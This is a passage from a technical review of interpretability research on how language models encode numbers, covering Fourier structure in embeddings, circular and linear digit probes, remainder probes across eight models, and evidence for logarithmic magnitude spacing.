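| LSTM with residual connections | 85% | 39% |

The models in the first two rows differ in architecture and in optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The optimizer does not explain the gap, since a transformer trained with the LSTM's optimizer still reached 72% on the units digit. Depth does not explain it either, since an LSTM with four layers did no better than the one with twelve.

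Residual connections, which transformers also use, add a layer's input to its output. When Fu and colleagues added them to the LSTM, the condition number of S_W fell from 8,569 to 1,048 and the probes began to work. This fits their explanation but does not isolate the cause, because residual connections also change how the training signal reaches the embeddings. A high condition number harms a probe only when the periodic signal lies along the noisiest directions, because otherwise the probe can ignore them.

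This may have happened in the LSTM. Its spectrum closely resembles that of the token frequencies, so Fu and colleagues suggest that its number embeddings capture little beyond how common each number is. An embedding direction that encodes token frequency would produce the usual peaks but leave numbers with the same last digit widely spread.

A thousand vectors in ten classes give S_W a rank of at most 990, so in 1,024 dimensions w_min is zero and the condition number is infinite. The finite condition numbers must therefore describe a reduced or adjusted matrix. Because their size depends on how the matrix was reduced or adjusted, the accuracy on held-out numbers is stronger evidence.

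### How circles can arise from word statistics

Theorem 1 takes the embeddings as given and does not explain why training should arrange anything in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive circles from the way words appear together in text. They start from word2vec, a method that learns word vectors from which words appear near each other. Earlier work had shown that vectors of this kind approximately factorize a matrix with the entries

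M(a, b) = 2 · (P_ab − P_a P_b) / (P_ab + P_a P_b).

Here P_a is the frequency of word a, and P_ab is how often a and b appear close together. The entry is positive if the pair occurs more often than chance. Each principal component of the resulting embeddings follows an eigenvector of M, a pattern of values over the words that M only rescales. The square root of the eigenvalue's size sets how far the embeddings extend along that component.

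Consider the twelve months, and suppose that P_ab/(P_a P_b) depends only on how far apart two months are in the calendar. M(a, b) is then a function c(b − a), and each row of the matrix is the row above shifted by one place. Such a matrix is called circulant. Applying it to a wave with k cycles per year, and writing d for b − a, gives

Σ c(b − a) · exp(2πikb/12) = exp(2πika/12) · Σ c(d) · exp(2πikd/12).

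For any function c, the matrix multiplies the wave by a constant, so the wave is an eigenvector. Since the distance from January to March is the same as from March to January, the sine and cosine with k cycles have the same eigenvalue and hence the same scale. Together they place the months on a circle. If c decreases smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, and a plot of the first two principal components shows the months in calendar order around a ring.

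In English Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that the matrix for the months is close to circulant. The months formed a ring both in word embeddings trained on that text and in the hidden states of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The ring remained in the word embeddings even after they removed all the statistics on months appearing together, because other seasonal words, such as "ski", tend to appear near particular months and so provide the missing information about their order. The proofs apply only to word2vec-style embeddings, and the agreement with Gemma is empirical.

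In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the argument from cycles to other symmetries. If a group of rearrangements leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged, that group determines which coordinates the embeddings can have. For a cycle, these are sine waves. They tested this on months, on the major and minor chords in Bach's chorales, and on stars and constellations, whose statistics are roughly unchanged by rotating the sky. They also warned that many families of words will have no such symmetry.

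If exact symmetry of this kind produced a period-10 circle, a number's last digit would be easy to read from its embedding. Each Fourier frequency would have its own coordinates, separate from any trend with the number's size, and all numbers ending in 7 would fall at one point on the circle. A spectral peak that comes only from how often each token occurs lacks this arrangement.

### Whether the symmetry fits numbers

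Karkada and colleagues treat number lines and historical years as open lines, which do not wrap around as months do. They prove that if co-occurrence decays exponentially with distance along an open line, the coordinates are again sine waves, and slower waves have larger amplitudes. This explains smooth, slightly rippled curves with the numbers in order of size, but it does not predict a peak at period 10. Such a peak would require numbers 10, 20 or 30 apart to co-occur more often than numbers 9 or 11 apart.

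Karkada and colleagues' experiments cover time and geography, so they do not test this for quantities. In *Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*, Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira counted the web pages that contained each number in December 2004, but they left open how numbers occur together.

Pajot, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2025), in *The compositional nature of number concepts*, measured how often the numbers from 1 to 99 appear in books in six languages. Frequency fell roughly as 1/n², with large peaks at multiples of 10 and smaller ones at multiples of 5. Dorogovtsev and colleagues found that the number of pages containing a number n fell roughly as n^−0.5 for powers of ten and n^−1.3 for numbers that do not end in zero. Round numbers therefore stand out more as numbers get larger, and *Rounding and magnitude* reports the same tendency in two large collections of English.

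Uneven frequencies do not by themselves break the symmetry, because M compares each pair with what the two frequencies would predict. But the premise probably fails, because that comparison probably depends on more than the distance between the numbers. People who round probably mention 50 and 60 together more often than 53 and 63, even allowing for how common each number is. Size may also matter. According to *Numbers in Context*, Rinaldi and Marelli found from word vectors that people use larger numbers less precisely, which suggests that 903 and 908 share more of their contexts than 3 and 8 do. Even for years, Karkada and colleagues found kinks in the curves measured in word embeddings at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers unusually heavily.

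A peak at period 10 and a readable units digit could still occur under these conditions, since they require only that class means differ along suitable directions. An evenly spaced digit circle also requires a step from 0 to 1 to be equivalent to a step from 3 to 4. If round numbers behave differently from other numbers, 0 and 5 may deviate from the pattern of the other digits.

The tokenizer can also produce periodic similarity that these word statistics do not predict. Gemma 2 2B's tokenizer splits years into single digits, and Karkada and colleagues found that the model's hidden states for years such as 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another, which they attribute to the shared final digits. In the word embeddings, each year is a single word, so different years have no digit tokens in common.

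## Probes that read individual digits and remainders

The best-known evidence for digit circles comes from probes that Levy and Geva trained on the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They borrowed the method from research on days of the week and months of the year and applied it separately to each decimal place of a number.

### How the circular probe works

The probe has a target point for every digit. In base b, the target for digit t is

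circle(t) = (cos(2πt/b), sin(2πt/b)),

which in base 10 puts the digits 36 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1. The probe itself is a matrix P with two rows, so multiplying it by a hidden state h gives a point in the plane. Training picks the P that minimizes the total squared distance between these points and their targets:

Σ ‖P h(x) − circle(xᵢ)‖², summed over the training numbers x,

where xᵢ is the digit of x in place i. To read a digit, Levy and Geva find the angle of the point P h with atan2, a function that returns a point's direction from the origin. They convert the angle to the range from 0 to 2π and multiply it by b/2π. The nearest whole number is the digit. Every decimal place has its own P at every layer, and joining the digits gives the number.

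Suppose the three probes for 375 return the points in this table:

| Place | Correct digit | Target angle | Probe's output | Angle of output | Angle × 10/360° | Digit read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 3 | 108° | (−0.2, 0.9) | 102.5° | 2.85 | 3 |
| Tens | 7 | 252° | (−0.4, −0.8) | 243.4° | 6.76 | 7 |
| Units | 5 | 180° | (−0.7, 0.1) | 171.9° | 4.77 | 5 |

None of the outputs matches its target exactly, but each angle is within 18 degrees of the correct one, so the probes read 375 correctly. An output's distance from the origin doesn't affect the digit. An angle of 350 degrees gives 9.72, which rounds to 10 and counts as 0, so 9 and 0 are neighbours on the circle.

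Levy and Geva prompted the models with each number from 1 to 2000 on its own. They counted a prediction for one of the 200 held-out numbers as correct only if every digit was right.

### Decimal digits and other bases

Averaged over the layers from 3 up, the probes got 91% of held-out numbers fully right in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. At the best layer the figures were 96% and 100%, although Levy and Geva chose that layer by its score on the same 200 held-out numbers. They also trained probes for the digits of the same numbers in other bases:

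| Base | Digits in 1999 | Llama 3 8B, average | Mistral 7B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 16% | 13% | 24% | 28% |
| 4 | 6 | 16% | 13% | 25% | 22% |
| 5 | 5 | 67% | 72% | 84% | 98% |
| 9 | 4 | 7% | 8% | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 4 | 91% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| 11 | 4 | 8% | 12% | 12% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 14% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3% |

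The averages for bases 3, 6 to 8 and 12 to 14 were between 2% and 8%.

Bases 9 and 11 are the most useful comparison with base 10, because 1999 has four digits in all three and the points on the circle are about as far apart. A probe flexible enough to read any pattern would have done nearly as well in those bases as in base 10. Base 2 is a harsher test because all eleven digits have to be right. If errors in different digits were independent, Llama 3 8B's 16% accuracy on whole numbers in base 2 would mean about 85% accuracy per digit, compared with 98% in base 10 and 51% in base 9.

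Base 5 did much better than the alternatives. Levy and Geva do not explain why, but the result complicates their conclusion that the models represent numbers digit by digit in base 10. The last base-5 digit is the remainder mod 5, which depends only on the decimal units digit. The second-to-last depends on both the tens and units digits. For example, 370 is 2440 in base 5 and 375 is 3000, so this digit changes from 4 to 0 although the decimal tens digit is 7 in both numbers. Within each run of ten numbers with the same tens digit, it advances by one step when the units digit passes from 4 to 5, which is a turn of 72 degrees on the probe's circle.

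If the hidden state were a sum of separate parts, one for each decimal digit, changing the units digit from 4 to 5 would shift the probe's output by the same distance in the same direction, whatever the tens digit. But the turn can start from any of five points on the circle, and each requires a shift in a different direction. The least-squares fit would put the output halfway between the two candidates, so choosing between them would be right only about half the time. A probe could not get all five digits right 67% of the time from such a code. The hidden states must therefore also contain features that combine decimal digits, such as a value circle of period 25.

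Probes that read the whole number from one circle of 2,000 points had an average accuracy below 1%. This is only weak evidence against such a circle, because neighbouring points are 0.18 degrees apart and the output has to fall within 0.09 degrees of its target. Reading a decimal digit allows an error 200 times as large. At Mistral 7B's best layer, reading a circle of 1,000 points and a separate thousands digit identified 14% of held-out numbers exactly, which is far above chance.

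Levy and Geva also tested the Llama 3 8B probes, which were trained only on numerals, on the words "zero" to "fifty". Accuracy peaked at layer 14, where the probes got 35 of the 51 words right (68.6%). The probes must therefore detect something that the hidden states for "22" and "twenty-two" share. But English number words are largely decimal, so the result does not show that the model converts quantities into decimal digits.

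### Whether the digits lie on a circle

A circular probe can succeed even if the model's layout isn't circular. A model could give each units digit its own coordinate, equal to 1 for numbers ending in that digit and 0 for all others. The ten digits would then be equally far apart, so 0 would be no closer to 1 than to 5. Yet a matrix whose ten columns are the ten target points would send every digit to its place on the circle. A matrix could do this equally well for any of the 181,440 possible orders of the digits around the circle, counting rotations and reflections as the same order.

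Retraining the probe with the digits in a scrambled order could test for a real circle. If the digits lie on a circle in the hidden states and differ in little else, only the natural order should work well, whereas every order should work if the digits are all equally far apart. Levy and Geva do not report such a test. Their comparison of bases shows that decimal digits are especially easy to read, but not how those digits are arranged.

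A more common control would not show whether the layout is circular either. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes one in which the researchers shuffle the labels among individual training examples and refit the probe. If the labels were digits, numbers ending in 7 would get many different labels, so the probe should fail in either case.

Levy and Geva found linear probes less effective than circular ones, though they give no figures, and they relate this to other evidence that some features are non-linear. But a ten-class linear classifier can reproduce any circular probe. A circular probe picks the digit whose target is nearest in angle to P h. That target has the largest dot product with P h, and each dot product is a weighted sum of the coordinates of h.

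Their linear probes may have been more restricted, predicting the digit as a quantity from 0 to 9 along a line. Relative to the spread of the targets in any one direction, a circle allows about two and a half times as much error as a line before a prediction lands closer to the wrong digit. A circular probe could be more accurate for that reason alone, even if the model represented all ten digits as equally distant from one another.

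Fu and colleagues compared a circular probe with a full linear classifier on the embeddings of a small model they had trained on nine-digit addition. The circular probe read 84% of held-out units digits correctly, while the linear classifier was nearly perfect, so the ten digits evidently differ in ways that a single plane does not capture.

#### Projections without labels

Levy and Geva plotted Llama 3 8B's layer 2 hidden states for the numbers 0 to 999 on their first two principal components. These components are calculated without digit labels, so they cannot force the digits into a circle. In the plot, the numbers as a whole form a half circle, and 0 to 99 form another at its edge, with the numbers in order of size along each. Levy and Geva suggest that this is because the tens and hundreds digits are represented in a circle.

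An open number line would look much the same. Karkada and colleagues showed that the coordinates of such a line can be smooth waves, and plotting the two slowest against each other gives an arch. If the hundreds digit were on a closed circle, the 900s would be near the numbers below 100, whereas on an arch they are at opposite ends.

The separate arc for 0 to 99 may reflect the number of digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* compared distances between hidden states in six models, including versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Numbers on opposite sides of 10 or 100 were farther apart than their sizes alone would predict, with little or no such effect at 15 or 150. The effect at 10 occurred even in Llama 3, which represents each of 9 and 10 as a single token.

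Size tends to dominate these layouts. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) found that the logarithm of the number explained 55–63% of the variance in the distances between hidden states, compared with 8–15% for the number of digits. A plot of the first two components would then mostly show size, and any digit circle in later components would not appear in it.

Linear probes can also read a property whose values don't form an orderly shape in the hidden states. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) used linear probes to predict the order of magnitude of numbers in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. At the best layers, the probes explained 54–69% of its variance on held-out examples. But when Bassi and Tomar averaged the hidden states for each order of magnitude and plotted the principal components, the averages did not form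 a clear ordered curve. For the column number in a table, by contrast, a single component captured over 90% of the variance among the averages.

Levy and Geva averaged the layer 5 hidden states of Llama 3 8B over all numbers with the same tens digit and found a circular pattern among the ten averages. This is better evidence of a real arrangement, since ten equally distant points would have no preferred order. But it can't distinguish a circle based on the tens digit from one based on the number's value with period 100, because averaging merges numbers such as 370 and 379.

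#### How much of the layout a circle explains

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) tested for a ring more strictly, in an experiment that did not involve numbers. The text contained a hidden variable that moved among eight values arranged in a ring. The model's average hidden states for the eight values formed a circle on their principal components. The circle disappeared when the analysis used only text from before the variable's first change, so the model's memory of earlier values could have produced the circle. A Fourier method then found a plane in which the averages followed the ring's order, and this plane explained 38% of the variance among them.

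When eight points are all equally far from one another, any plane in the space they span explains 2/7 of the variance, or 29%, while the plane of a perfect ring explains all of it. By this measure, the ring was a fairly small part of the layout. A report of a digit circle would be more informative if it gave the share of variance explained by the circle's plane, which could be compared with the baseline for ten digits of 2/9, or 22%.

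The embedding spectra have peaks at periods 2 and 5, so the units digit cannot be represented by a plain circle, which would have power only at period 10. The average embeddings of the ten digits must therefore differ in several planes or directions. They may form a circle in one plane, while another direction separates even digits from odd ones.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) had also found evidence of mod-10 structure earlier, using a method without labels. In *Successor Heads*, they studied attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) that turn an item in a series into the next one, such as Monday into Tuesday. They analysed the language model Pythia-1.4B with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some of these features tracked an item's position in its series mod 10.

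A linear probe then gave the right remainder for 94 of 102 non-numeral tokens that were absent from its training data. Gould and colleagues also found neurons that fired with a period of 10. The mod-10 account had limits for days of the week and letters. These results are good evidence for a period of 10, but they concern only the units digit and don't establish that the ten values lie around a circle.

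### Remainders in eight pretrained models

A linear classifier does not assume any arrangement of the classes, so remainder probes avoid the problem of circular layout. Fu and colleagues trained such probes on the embedding matrices of eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. They used every number below 1,000 that had its own token, which left between 819 and 1,000 numbers per model. The table gives κ on held-out numbers, in percent:

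| Model | mod 2 | mod 5 | mod 10 | mod 4 | mod 8 | mod 3 | mod 6 | mod 9 | mod 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | 9.6 | −6.9 | −9.4 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 32.0 | −10.4 | 4.0 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | 35.2 | −2.9 | −7.1 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 99.3 | 30.6 | 5.7 |
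| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | 60.6 | −1.1 | −10.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 48.5 | 53.4 | 3.3 | −8.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | 97.4 | 10.5 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 92.0 | 84.4 |

The remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the units digit, and κ is above 98% for all three in every model. The units digit is therefore easy to read from the embedding before any layer has processed it.

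The remainder mod 4 depends on the last two digits and the remainder mod 8 on the last three. A probe that recovered only a number's remainder mod 4 would narrow its remainder mod 8 to two possibilities, and guessing between them would give a κ of 43%. Most of the models score near or below that, so their probes recover little about the remainder mod 8 beyond what the remainder mod 4 provides. The exception is DeepSeek-V3, with a κ of 95.4%.

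Remainders mod 3, 7 and 9 depend on every digit. For 3 and 9, a number has the same remainder as the sum of its digits. The digits of 375 add up to 15, which leaves 0 mod 3 and 6 mod 9. For 7, a three-digit number has the same remainder as the sum of twice its hundreds digit, three times its tens digit and its units digit. For 375, that sum is 6 + 21 + 5 = 32, which leaves 4 mod 7.

Several of these scores are clearly below zero. GPT-2 XL's κ of −12.8% for mod 7 means the probe was right about 3% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. The likely reason is that the probe predicts a held-out number's remainder from those of numbers with similar embeddings. If 375 most resembles numbers one step away in a single digit, such as 374, 385 and 475, the probe will tend to do worse than guessing, because none of them has the same remainder as 375 mod 3, 7 or 9. If size and decimal digits largely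 determine which embeddings are similar, scores should therefore fall below chance.

### Remainders that decimal digits do not explain

On the strictest decimal account, each embedding is a sum of separate parts, one for each digit. Such an embedding would contain the information needed for mod 7, because a number's digits determine all its remainders, but a logistic regression probe could hardly use it. Among numbers with any given remainder mod 7, each digit is about equally common in each decimal place, so the average embeddings of the seven remainder classes would nearly coincide. By the *LEACE* result on equal class averages, the probe would then gain almost nothing from the embeddings.

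Even GPT-2 does not fit the strict account, in which embeddings encode each digit only separately. Under that account, a probe could reach a κ of at most about 47% for mod 4, but probes reach 64.5% on GPT-2 and 77.6% on GPT-2 XL. Their embeddings must therefore contain features that combine the tens and units digits. The base-5 results suggest the same for the hidden states of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

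A looser account allows such combinations but limits the model to periods that divide a power of ten, including 4, 8 and 25. This fits both GPT-2 models, whose probes do no better than chance on mod 3, 7 and 9. It doesn't fit Mamba 2.8B or Llama 3 8B, where κ for mod 3 is above 99%. It fits DeepSeek-V3 least, where κ is 84.4% for mod 7 and 92.0% for mod 9. Memorizing individual numbers cannot explain these scores, because the probe had to classify numbers it had not trained on.

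Value circles with periods 3, 7 and 9 would be enough to produce the DeepSeek-V3 results. *Language models learn universal representations of numbers* reports that different model families develop equivalent sinusoidal structures, and a sine wave over the integers can have any period. But a linear classifier does not show whether the classes lie on circles, so DeepSeek-V3 might separate them in some other way.

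It is also unclear why DeepSeek-V3 differs from the others. Fu and colleagues suggest that these remainders become readable in larger or newer models. The three Llama models fit this for mod 3, with κ rising from 34.3% to 73.7% to 99.8% as size increases. But Mamba 2.8B scores 99.4% and the larger Falcon-Mamba 7B scores 48.5%, so size can't be the only factor. For mod 7 and mod 9, only DeepSeek-V3 scores high, and it differs from the other seven models in training text and design as well as size.

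## Probes that read a number's exact value or its size

Digit and remainder probes read one part of a number. Other probes are designed to read the whole number or its rough size, and the researchers who built them have described the encoding as linear, logarithmic or sinusoidal. Some of this disagreement arises because "linear" has two meanings here. It can mean that a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates recovers some quantity, or that equal steps in the number produce equal steps in the vector. A logarithmic number line is linear only in the first sense, because a weighted sum recovers log n but 1 and 2 lie as far apart as 500 and 1,000.

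### Regression on value and size

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, trained probes to predict an integer's value from its embedding. They fitted each probe to a random 80% of the integers in a range and tested it on the rest. Besides GloVe and word2vec, they tested two early language models: ELMo, which builds word vectors from characters, and BERT, which uses word pieces. The table gives the root-mean-square error, roughly the size of a typical miss, for the integers 0 to 999:

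| Embedding | Linear regression | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 275.4 | 292.9 |
| BERT | 64.4 | 29.0 |
| word2vec | 29.0 | 18.8 |
| GloVe | 23.3 | 13.8 |
| ELMo | 21.5 | 13.5 |
| Untrained character network | – | 9.7 |

Guessing the middle of the range every time would give an error of about 289, so the probes learned nothing useful from random vectors. With GloVe, the linear probe explained more than 99% of the variance, but if its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 23, rounding its output gives the exact integer less than 2% of the time.

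The best result in the table comes from a network with random weights that converts a number's characters into a vector. The network had learned nothing about quantity, but its vectors kept enough information about the digits for the probe to recover the value. The probes failed outside their training range. After training on integers from −500 to 500, the word2vec probe's predictions mostly fell as the numbers rose, and the BERT probe's predictions for larger numbers stayed near the top of the training range.

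Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, applied regression to the hidden states of Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B at the last digit of each number. They used 9,000 addition questions, with 1,000 for each number length from two to ten digits. Their probes predict log₂ n, so "linearly" in the title means that the prediction is a weighted sum of the hidden state's components, not that the numbers are evenly spaced.

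At every layer, the predictions correlated strongly with the correct logarithms, but fewer than half were within 1% of the correct number. Even a prediction within 1% is often inexact. A prediction within 1% of 375 could be any of seven integers, from 372 to 378, and one within 1% of a ten-digit number could be any of tens of millions.

The correlation is also weaker evidence than it looks, because with nine lengths equally common, the number of digits alone accounts for about 99% of the variance in log₂ n. In the first layer of Llama 2 7B, the probe seems to have used little else, since numbers of the same length received similar predictions. By layer 10, the predictions were close to the correct values. Zhu and colleagues also ran a control in which the probe had to predict a random number with the same length as the numbers in the question. The probe did clearly worse on this control,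 which suggests more strongly than the correlation does that the hidden states contain more than length.

A small neural network did no better than the linear probe, and Zhu and colleagues took this as evidence that the encoding is linear or nearly so. But the network had one output and about 7,200 training questions with numbers of up to ten digits, so it could easily have failed to learn to assemble an exact value from separate digits. Levy and Geva's circular probes read every digit correctly for 92% of held-out numbers in Mistral 7B, which Zhu and colleagues also tested. Levy and Geva used numbers only up to 2,000, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the regression missed information that was present.

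Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested whether one probe for log size could read both ordinary numerals and scientific notation, as in "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" In Mistral 7B, the probe's median error on such questions was about 2.3%. When two numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing their predicted sizes identified the larger one no better than chance.

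Yuchi and colleagues gave seven open models one worked example and asked which of two numbers in different notations was larger. The models were right only 50–70% of the time, and Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B almost always named the second number. The difficulty lay in mixing notations, because the models compared two numbers in the same notation perfectly. A classifier trained on the hidden state at the end of the question chose the larger number 94–99% of the time, which means a probe could read an answer that the model did not give.

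### Probes for the exact integer

Kadlčík and colleagues suspected that regression was the wrong tool for number embeddings with a wave-like structure. They compared four probes on the embedding matrices of models with a token for every integer from 0 to 999. With x for a number's embedding, the probes are

linear: aᵀx + b

log-linear: exp(aᵀx + b) − 1

sinusoidal: (W_out S)ᵀ(W_in x)

binary: (W_out B)ᵀ(W_in x).

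Training determines the values of a, b, W_in and W_out. The first two probes output a number, which Kadlčík and colleagues round to the nearest integer. The other two score every integer and output the one with the highest score. W_in reduces the embedding to 100 coordinates, and W_out maps a fixed code for each integer into the same space. The code consists of sine and cosine values in S and the integer's binary digits in B.

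On held-out numbers, the sinusoidal probe consistently beat the other probes and was nearly perfect on almost every model except OLMo 2 32B. For Llama 3 1B, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999, for an accuracy of 99.6%.

The binary probe is a useful control because it has the same two learned matrices as the wave probe. Binary codes worked less well than waves, which suggests that the matrices are not flexible enough to decode any set of vectors. Binary codes fit the embeddings poorly. Four binary digits change between 375 (101110111) and 376 (101111000), and only the last binary digit has a period that regularly stands out in the embedding spectra.

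The sinusoidal probe has zero accuracy on held-out numbers when it is trained on random vectors or shuffled embeddings. It might still fit the training numbers in both cases, so this failure shows that the probe depends on a regular relation between the vectors and numerical order.

The comparison with regression is less fair. Kadlčík and colleagues fitted the linear and log-linear probes by least squares to about 950 numbers at a time. An embedding in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so a linear probe can match all its training numbers exactly and still predict the held-out ones badly. Zhu and colleagues used ridge regression, which reduces this problem by penalizing large weights. Even so, a regression would need an error below 0.5 on a scale of 1,000 to identify the exact integer, so a better method of fitting probably would not close the gap.

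#### One sine wave per feature

The success of this sinusoidal probe does not prove that embeddings consist of a few clean waves. Any pattern over the integers 0 to 999 is a sum of enough waves, and W_out can mix the waves in S freely. Several of the same researchers therefore designed a stricter probe in *Language models learn universal representations of numbers*. It gives each integer n the score

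Σ zⱼ · aⱼ · sin(fⱼn + φⱼ), summed over the features j,

where zⱼ is the j-th coordinate of W_in x. Each feature has one wave, and training chooses its amplitude aⱼ, frequency fⱼ and phase φⱼ.

Suppose the vector for 375 has the features sin(375f) and cos(375f). If the probe multiplies them by sin(fn) and cos(fn) respectively and adds the products, each candidate number n gets the score cos(f(n − 375)), which is highest at n = 375. A wave of period 10 gives 365 and 385 the same score as 375, so the probe needs other waves to separate them. Nanda and colleagues' small model scored answers to modular addition in a similar way.

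The researchers tested the probe at every layer of six models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. Its accuracy on held-out numbers was above 90% in most cases, and most scores below 80% came from the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked on most of the others. The probe relied on a few waves in the middle layers but needed many features with small weights in the first and last layers.

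For longer numbers, the probe used the hidden state at the last token to identify the number's earlier tokens. In Llama 3.2 1B, it identified the token immediately before the last one 99% of the time, but accuracy fell quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, and the fifth token back was almost unreadable. The precise readings for numbers below 1,000 therefore do not extend to arbitrarily long numbers.

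A high score on the strict probe does not distinguish digit circles from value circles either, because the probe needs only approximate agreement with a wave, which digit circles provide. Even if a model had only a digit circle for each decimal place, a wave of period 100 that peaks in the middle of the run from 370 to 379 would score each of those numbers above the numbers 10 higher and 10 lower. With waves of periods 10 and 1,000 added at suitable amplitudes, the probe would recover every number from 0 to 999.

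### Templates and ordinary text

Regression studies often use a fixed template, such as an addition question in which only the numbers change. *Language models learn universal representations of numbers* tested whether this matters by comparing two strict probes on Llama 3.2 1B, one trained on mathematical templates and the other on ordinary text, including recipes, medical codes, legal dates and word problems. Both did well on new numbers in the kind of text they were trained on. The probe trained on ordinary text also worked on the templates, but the one trained on templates was unreliable on ordinary text.

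The likely reason is that the template puts the same words around the number in every training example. The hidden states differ mainly because of the number, so the probe can use any direction that changes with it. In a recipe, some of those directions may also change with the ingredient, the unit or the earlier words, and training on the template doesn't penalize the probe for using them. Varied text adds differences among the vectors for the same number, so a probe trained on it has to find directions where these differences are small.

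Yuchi and colleagues found the same problem with log size. In Mistral 7B, a probe trained on ordinary numerals explained only 56% of the variance for numbers in scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation explained 34% for ordinary numerals. A probe trained on both explained more than 99.8%. A probe trained and tested on real scientific papers explained 51% of the variance, with a median error of 19%. Yuchi and colleagues attribute the lower error on templates, 2.3%, to overfitting to a specific prompt. They also suggest that the model may encode numbers with different roles in a paper, perhaps a year and a measurement, along different directions.

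This problem affects claims about hidden states, most of which are based on templates. Kadlčík and colleagues' readings of the embedding matrix avoid it because the vector for 375 is the same in every text.

### The case for a logarithmic number line

A regression can show that a number's size is readable along some direction, but not how far apart the vectors for different numbers lie. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, studied this spacing with numbers clustered around powers of ten. They gave the model three examples of copying a number, had it copy another, and took the hidden state just before it wrote the answer.

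They reduced these vectors to one dimension with principal component analysis (PCA), which does not use the numbers' values, and with partial least squares (PLS), which finds a direction along which the vectors vary with those values. They then estimated β, the factor by which the gap between neighbouring clusters changes from one pair to the next. On a logarithmic scale β is 1. On a linear scale it is about 10, because the gap from 100 to 1,000 is ten times the gap from 10 to 100.

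| Model | Rank correlation with size, PCA | β, PCA | β, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

With PCA, most models have β values near or below 1, which means logarithmic spacing or stronger compression. Llama 3.1 8B hardly keeps the numbers in order, so its β means little. With PLS, the spacing looks less compressed in every model, although the Mistral estimate is very uncertain.

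The spacing between numbers may depend on the direction along which it is measured, though AlQuabeh and colleagues conclude that PLS hides the true spacing. If an embedding encoded size only as log n, a linear regression on n over 0 to 999 could explain only about three quarters of the variance, with an error of about 140. Wallace and colleagues' linear probe for GloVe had an error of 23. GloVe's vectors must therefore contain other directions that, combined with any logarithmic one, give a nearly even scale.

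Length also partly explains the PCA results. When AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with random strings of letters with the same number of tokens, the main direction still ordered the strings by length fairly well in Mistral 7B and Pythia 2.8B, with a correlation of 0.89 in both. For numbers, though, the main direction accounted for about twice as much of the variance, so length was probably not the only factor.

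#### The preregistered comparison

The most systematic evidence for logarithmic spacing comes from *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, for which Jon-Paul Cacioli preregistered the hypotheses and analyses. Weber's law states that the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities is proportional to the size of the quantities. Cacioli placed each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five short sentences, averaged the hidden states for each number, and compared the distances between all 325 pairs with linear and logarithmic predictions.

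In Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, the logarithmic prediction fitted better than the linear one at all 16 layers in the upper half of each model. At Llama's best layers, it explained 83–88% of the variance in distances, compared with 14–32% for the linear prediction. The logarithmic prediction also fitted better at every layer tested in Qwen 2.5 7B, which Cacioli added later. Digit count had a separate but much smaller effect.

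These results are good evidence that size on a roughly logarithmic scale dominates the distances between numbers of very different magnitudes. They provide little evidence about periodic structure because of the numbers chosen. The test set contains 1 to 10, 15, the multiples of 10 from 20 to 90, and 100, 150, 200, 300, 500, 700 and 1,000. Of the 17 values from 10 up, 16 end in 0 and the other is 15. A units-digit circle would put those 16 numbers at the same point, so it could hardly affect the distances between them, however clear it was in the model.

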